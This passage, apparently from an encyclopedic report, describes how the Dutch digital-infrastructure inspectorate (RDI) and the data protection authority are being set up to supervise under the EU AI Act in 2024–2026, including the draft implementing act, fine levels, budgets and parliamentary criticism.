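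The RDI and the AP would also jointly coordinate the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, where the member states consult each other, and run the regulatory sandbox, in which developers can test a system and discuss the rules with supervisors. In *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly* (2024), the RDI's announcement of the second advice, Van Dijk cited the sandbox as an example of supervision that leaves room for innovation. The RDI and the AP would also build expertise on general-purpose models for the other supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models themselves, but national authorities often have to judge the products that companies build on them. The AP and RDI wanted national supervisors to help identify "systemic risks" from these models. The AI Act's recitals list problems of human control among such risks, but the AP and RDI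 did not discuss these problems separately.

The AP and the RDI both stood to gain tasks from their own advice, which is a reason for some caution. But the Inspectieraad and a platform of digital supervisors approved each version, so the sector inspectorates had a chance to object. The reasons for a broad authority are also fairly strong. They are weaker for also making the AP one of the authorities protecting fundamental rights, along with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The two agencies acknowledged that the AP would have to take account of its two roles in its internal organisation. The government cited this part of the advice in a paper in the records of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament.

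In its position paper, the RDI had urged parliament to put the sector supervisor first, because that supervisor could best weigh the risks. Its examples were banks, medical equipment and traffic systems, where the existing supervisor would have the power to act. That advice is hard to reconcile with the AP's large role in schools and workplaces. The education and labour inspectorates would have a say in priorities and keep their existing powers over schools and employers, but they would not enforce the AI Act.

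The authors also pointed out a gap in the RDI's own field. The AI Act defined critical infrastructure differently from European laws on cybersecurity and resilience, so some companies that those laws treat as critical could use AI without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. The authors asked ministries and supervisors to decide how to deal with this when they prepared the Dutch implementing act.

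The AP and RDI asked ministers to appoint the supervisors for the prohibited practices first, because the AI Act's prohibitions would apply only six months after it entered into force in August 2024.

They insisted that supervisors, including the sector inspectorates that would advise the AP without being market surveillance authorities themselves, could take on new tasks only with enough staff and money. They gave no amounts, and each supervisor still had to assess what its tasks would require. For CE-marked products, they could not yet say how many companies would come under supervision, partly because the AI Act and the older product laws use different terms for the businesses involved.

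Supervisors are normally funded through the ministry responsible for each of them. The RDI's position paper suggested that central funding for the whole government might suit AI supervision better, and reminded members of parliament that they had the final say over the budget. The 2020 review had shown that the RDI had experienced the funding problem itself.

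## The RDI's AI Act role and her position in 2025 and 2026

The cabinet announced its decision on AI supervision more than 17 months after Van Dijk co-signed the final advice. Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for economic affairs, explained the decision to parliament on 20 April 2026 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). She proposed ten market surveillance authorities, including the RDI and the AP, and wrote that nobody yet had this new legal task. The Netherlands should have named its authorities by 2 August 2025 under the AI Act.

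Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had prioritised careful design and accepted that the implementing act would be late. The AI Act binds companies directly, even without a Dutch law, but Dutch supervisors get their formal task and powers only when the implementing act enters into force. The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but in April 2026 no Dutch supervisor could yet enforce them under the Act. The AP and the RDI had asked for supervisors for the prohibitions to be appointed first.

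### The state of the law

The Dutch government put its draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, out for six weeks of public consultation in April 2026. Consultation is optional for laws that implement EU rules, but the ministry's Directie Digitale Economie thought it desirable because of the public attention to AI. Meanwhile, the intended supervisors had to assess whether they could carry out the work. One of them, the financial regulator AFM, reported to the finance minister on 11 June in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026).

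After that, the ministry planned to bring the bill to the cabinet around the summer and then ask for advice from the Council of State, which reviews all Dutch bills. The bill could go to the Tweede Kamer only after that advice and once the government had found all the money for it. Both houses of parliament would then have to pass it. On that schedule, the act was very unlikely to be in force by December 2026. The April draft also had no date of entry into force, and its article on registering high-risk AI in critical infrastructure had only a heading.

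In mid-2026 the roles in Aerdts's letter were still proposals, so the RDI's only formal powers over AI came from older laws. For example, it could supervise algorithms that telecom companies use to keep their networks stable and secure. Its AI lab and working groups helped it prepare for the AI Act but gave it no power over companies.

The European timetable was also changing. Most requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The government discussed the proposal in a paper in the records of the Tweede Kamer. Negotiations were still under way in April 2026, and Aerdts expected the dates to move.

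A postponement would make the Dutch delay less harmful, because supervisors would have fewer rules to enforce in the meantime, but it would not help with the prohibitions, which already applied. The possibility of a postponement also made planning harder for companies. In its article on the start of the consultation, *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*, the trade magazine Security Management still told readers to expect full application around August 2026.

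### What the bill gives the RDI

The cabinet followed most of the joint advice, so the RDI would supervise AI in radio equipment and part of critical infrastructure, and the AP would supervise most other high-risk uses.

The clearest change concerned the courts, which the AP and the RDI had wanted the AP to supervise. The cabinet instead chose the procurator general at the Supreme Court for most courts, and the chair of the Council of State's judicial division for that division's own systems. Because the AI Act forbids supervision that harms the courts' independence, the bill gives these two supervisors no power to impose fines.

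The RDI would also be the central contact point for the Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with questions about AI supervision. It would assess the organisations that want to certify biometric AI systems. Together with the AP, it would coordinate the other supervisors and help them build expertise.

Neither the RDI nor the AP could overrule another supervisor, so this coordination would depend on persuasion. The supervisors would have to publish a cooperation agreement and interpret the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. The RDI and AP had said in their *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) that supervisors should solve the law's complexity among themselves and not pass it on to companies. Van Dijk repeated this aim in her foreword to the RDI's annual report for 2024, writing that companies should get a simple and consistent answer about what they must do. With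 ten supervisors, whether companies get such an answer depends heavily on how well the agreement works.

The bill gives the RDI's tasks to the minister of economic affairs, without naming the RDI, because the RDI is a state inspectorate that acts on the minister's behalf. The AP, an independent body, receives its powers directly.

For AI in medical devices, the bill names the inspector-general of the state health inspectorate, the IGJ, as the authority that checks compliance, and leaves enforcement to the health minister. It gives the RDI's inspector-general no equivalent position. The practical difference may be small, since the AI Act requires the authorities to work independently. But the bill does not contain the legal guarantee of independence that Van Dijk asked for in 2023. That guarantee may come from a separate framework act for state inspectorates, on which the RDI worked with other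 inspectorates in 2024.

The bill would also make one AP board member, who could not be the chair, responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could take no decision under the Act without that member's vote. The AP would have to keep its AI Act staff separate from its privacy staff, except for support services. The minister could set policy rules for the AP on cooperation and the regulatory sandbox, but not in sensitive fields such as law enforcement and migration.

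### An example: the electricity network and the job application

The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI systems that network operators use to detect dangerous overloads and switch off part of the electricity network. It also covers AI systems that employers use to rank job applicants. In both cases, the provider may assess its own system before selling it.

The RDI would probably supervise the network system. The bill assigns critical infrastructure to the ministers of economic affairs and of infrastructure, and leaves the division between them to a later regulation. The joint advice placed electricity mostly with the RDI. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component, meaning it protects people or the network itself. Software that only forecasts electricity prices would not count as a safety component.

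The AP would supervise the recruitment system and would need to work with the labour inspectorate. A diagram accompanying Aerdts's letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), lists recruitment, selection and personnel management among the AP's fields.

The RDI and the AP would have the same main powers. The AI Act provides access to documentation, training data and source code, and the bill would also let their inspectors use a false identity to get access to an AI system when their task required it. An AP inspector could, for instance, pose as an employer who wants to buy the recruitment system. Inspectors would have to record what they did and why. With an examining magistrate's permission, they could also enter a home without the resident's consent.

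If the network system cut off power when there was no danger, or the recruitment system ranked women lower for no good reason, the supervisor could order the provider to correct the fault. If that failed, it could restrict the system or take it off the market. It could also have the necessary measures carried out at the provider's expense and charge the provider for the investigation.

Fines would come on top of this. The bill refers to the maximum amounts in the AI Act:

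| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Incorrect or misleading information to the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The heaviest fine could apply to the recruitment system if it also inferred applicants' emotions from their faces, because the AI Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace.

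If the RDI ordered the two systems out of use, an employer could go back to reading applications, but a network operator might be left with a less safe network. The RDI would therefore have to know what would replace the safety system before ordering the operator to switch it off.

Until the implementing act is in force, both supervisors must rely on other laws. The AP can act if the employer or provider processes applicants' personal data unlawfully. The RDI can check whether the network operator controls its digital risks. Neither can enforce the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

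The RDI's recent record suggests that it would be willing to impose fines. In 2024 it published the results of an investigation into mobile operators' use of traffic data, which can reveal where callers are. It had fined Odido and VodafoneZiggo for using the data to count groups of people in an area, which the telecommunications law did not allow. Publishing the results was more open than the quiet approach Van Dijk had described in 2023. The RDI also promised in its later plans to publish more of its decisions, though one investigation does not prove a change of policy.

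### Staff and money

The RDI grew quickly while it waited for its new tasks. Its staff rose from 424 full-time posts in 2023 to 482 in 2024, and its turnover from €79.3 million to €90.5 million. It spent slightly less on external staff in 2024, partly because it had given some of them permanent posts. The growth had several causes. The same annual report lists new tasks on the accessibility of products and the cybersecurity of radio equipment, both from 2025, and, from late 2027, on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

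The RDI's plan for 2025 to 2029, *Verantwoord verweven* (October 2024), names AI and quantum technology as the most important disruptive technologies of the time. The RDI wrote that the companies it supervised were using AI more and more, and that it would have to invest in knowledge to understand the long-term effects. It expected to grow to 513 posts by 2029. It attributed this growth to new European rules on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical organisations, and did not mention the AI Act.

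A year later, the AI Act was much more prominent in the RDI's plan for 2026 to 2030, again titled *Verantwoord verweven*. In this plan, dated October 2025, the RDI wrote that it would finish preparing for its intended roles as supervisor, coordinator and contact point, and expected to start carrying them out in 2026. It would take on AI Act supervision only if it received enough structural (annually recurring) funding. It set the same condition for the Cyber Resilience Act.

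The RDI's planned budget rose from €97.4 million for 2025 to €111.8 million for 2026. Almost half of the increase came from the ministry of climate and energy, whose contribution rose from €7.1 million to €13.5 million. The budget has no separate line for AI, so it does not show how much the RDI could spend on the AI Act.

The RDI expected its staff to fall from 530 posts in 2026 to 509 in 2030, which is some cause for concern because the Cyber Resilience Act would add work from late 2027. It did not explain the decline. One likely reason is that it cannot budget for tasks whose funding has not been agreed, a problem the 2020 review had described.

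Aerdts did not meet the RDI's condition in her letter. She wrote that supervisors must be able to do the new work properly, which could mean extra money or new priorities within existing budgets. The supervisors were still calculating the costs. New priorities would be a poor solution for the RDI, because AI inspections would take staff from other work, such as cybersecurity or the radio spectrum. The bill must be fully funded before it goes to parliament. This offers some protection against an unfunded task, but a dispute about money could delay the act further.

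Dutch implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act was further along. The government had submitted the implementing bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening cyberweerbaarheid*, to the Tweede Kamer in the 2025–2026 session.

### Criticism in parliament

Five parliamentary groups responded to Aerdts's letter with written questions, which are in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). Their main concerns were the number of supervisors, the money and the delay.

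The liberal VVD wrote that the cabinet had explained its choice to spread supervision over ten authorities but had not justified it. The Christian democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which authority to contact. These concerns are reasonable, but the AI Act limited the cabinet's choice. It assigns regulated products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors unless a country has good reason to do otherwise, and seven of the ten authorities are such supervisors. The central contact point at the RDI should also help people who do not know which authority to contact.

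The right-wing JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, and which supervisor would lead when powers overlapped. This objection is stronger because the draft requires the supervisors to make agreements but does not say who decides if they disagree. An AI system in a hospital could raise questions about both medical safety and the treatment of staff, and a company could receive conflicting instructions.

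The left-wing PRO group thought it unrealistic to expect supervisors to take on the AI Act without considerably higher costs. It pointed out that the AP had repeatedly asked for more money for its existing tasks. D66, a social-liberal party, asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision must not suffer, and whether the authorities had enough technical expertise. The cabinet had not committed itself on either point in April.

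PRO also called late implementation of digital laws a pattern. The VVD asked whether the Commission might start legal proceedings against the Netherlands, and JA21 asked which powers supervisors had in the meantime. Aerdts's letter already covered part of JA21's question, describing the existing powers of the AP, the RDI and the consumer authority ACM. Those powers leave gaps because each covers AI only where it affects something an older law protects.

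### Van Dijk in 2025 and 2026

Van Dijk was still Inspector-General in the first half of 2026. On 30 January she signed the RDI's *Besluit van de inspecteur-generaal van de Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur* (2026), which withdrew the rules on who could sign for Agentschap Telecom, with effect from 1 January 2023. The rules had been out of use since the renaming. She also wrote the foreword to the RDI's annual report for 2025, which went to parliament on 17 June 2026. These documents do not establish who held the post in December.

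In her forewords from these years, she treats AI as part of a wider problem of dependence on digital technology. In October 2024 she wrote that AI and quantum technology were coming into use so quickly and so widely across society that supervision needed a new approach. She proposed cooperating with ministries, companies and other supervisors. In her foreword to the 2024 annual report she added that traditional ways of supervising were no longer enough.

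By October 2025 she was writing more about security. She described AI as an almost inexhaustible source of knowledge, with great opportunities for health care and education, but said the security risks of AI systems made the country vulnerable, as did geopolitical tension, cloud storage abroad and insecure connected products. She wrote that military and hybrid threats were coming closer and that the RDI was making sure the armed forces had room to respond.

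In the same foreword she acknowledged that the RDI faced a large task and that neither the legislation nor its designation as supervisor was ready, so part of its supervision was still in preparation. She wrote that the RDI would keep identifying and raising problems before the rules were in place, even on questions outside its formal powers. Such early warnings are useful when technology moves faster than legislation, and the RDI's work on guidance and standards shows what it can do without new powers. But companies can ignore a warning, and the RDI could not yet use the AI Act to make them comply.
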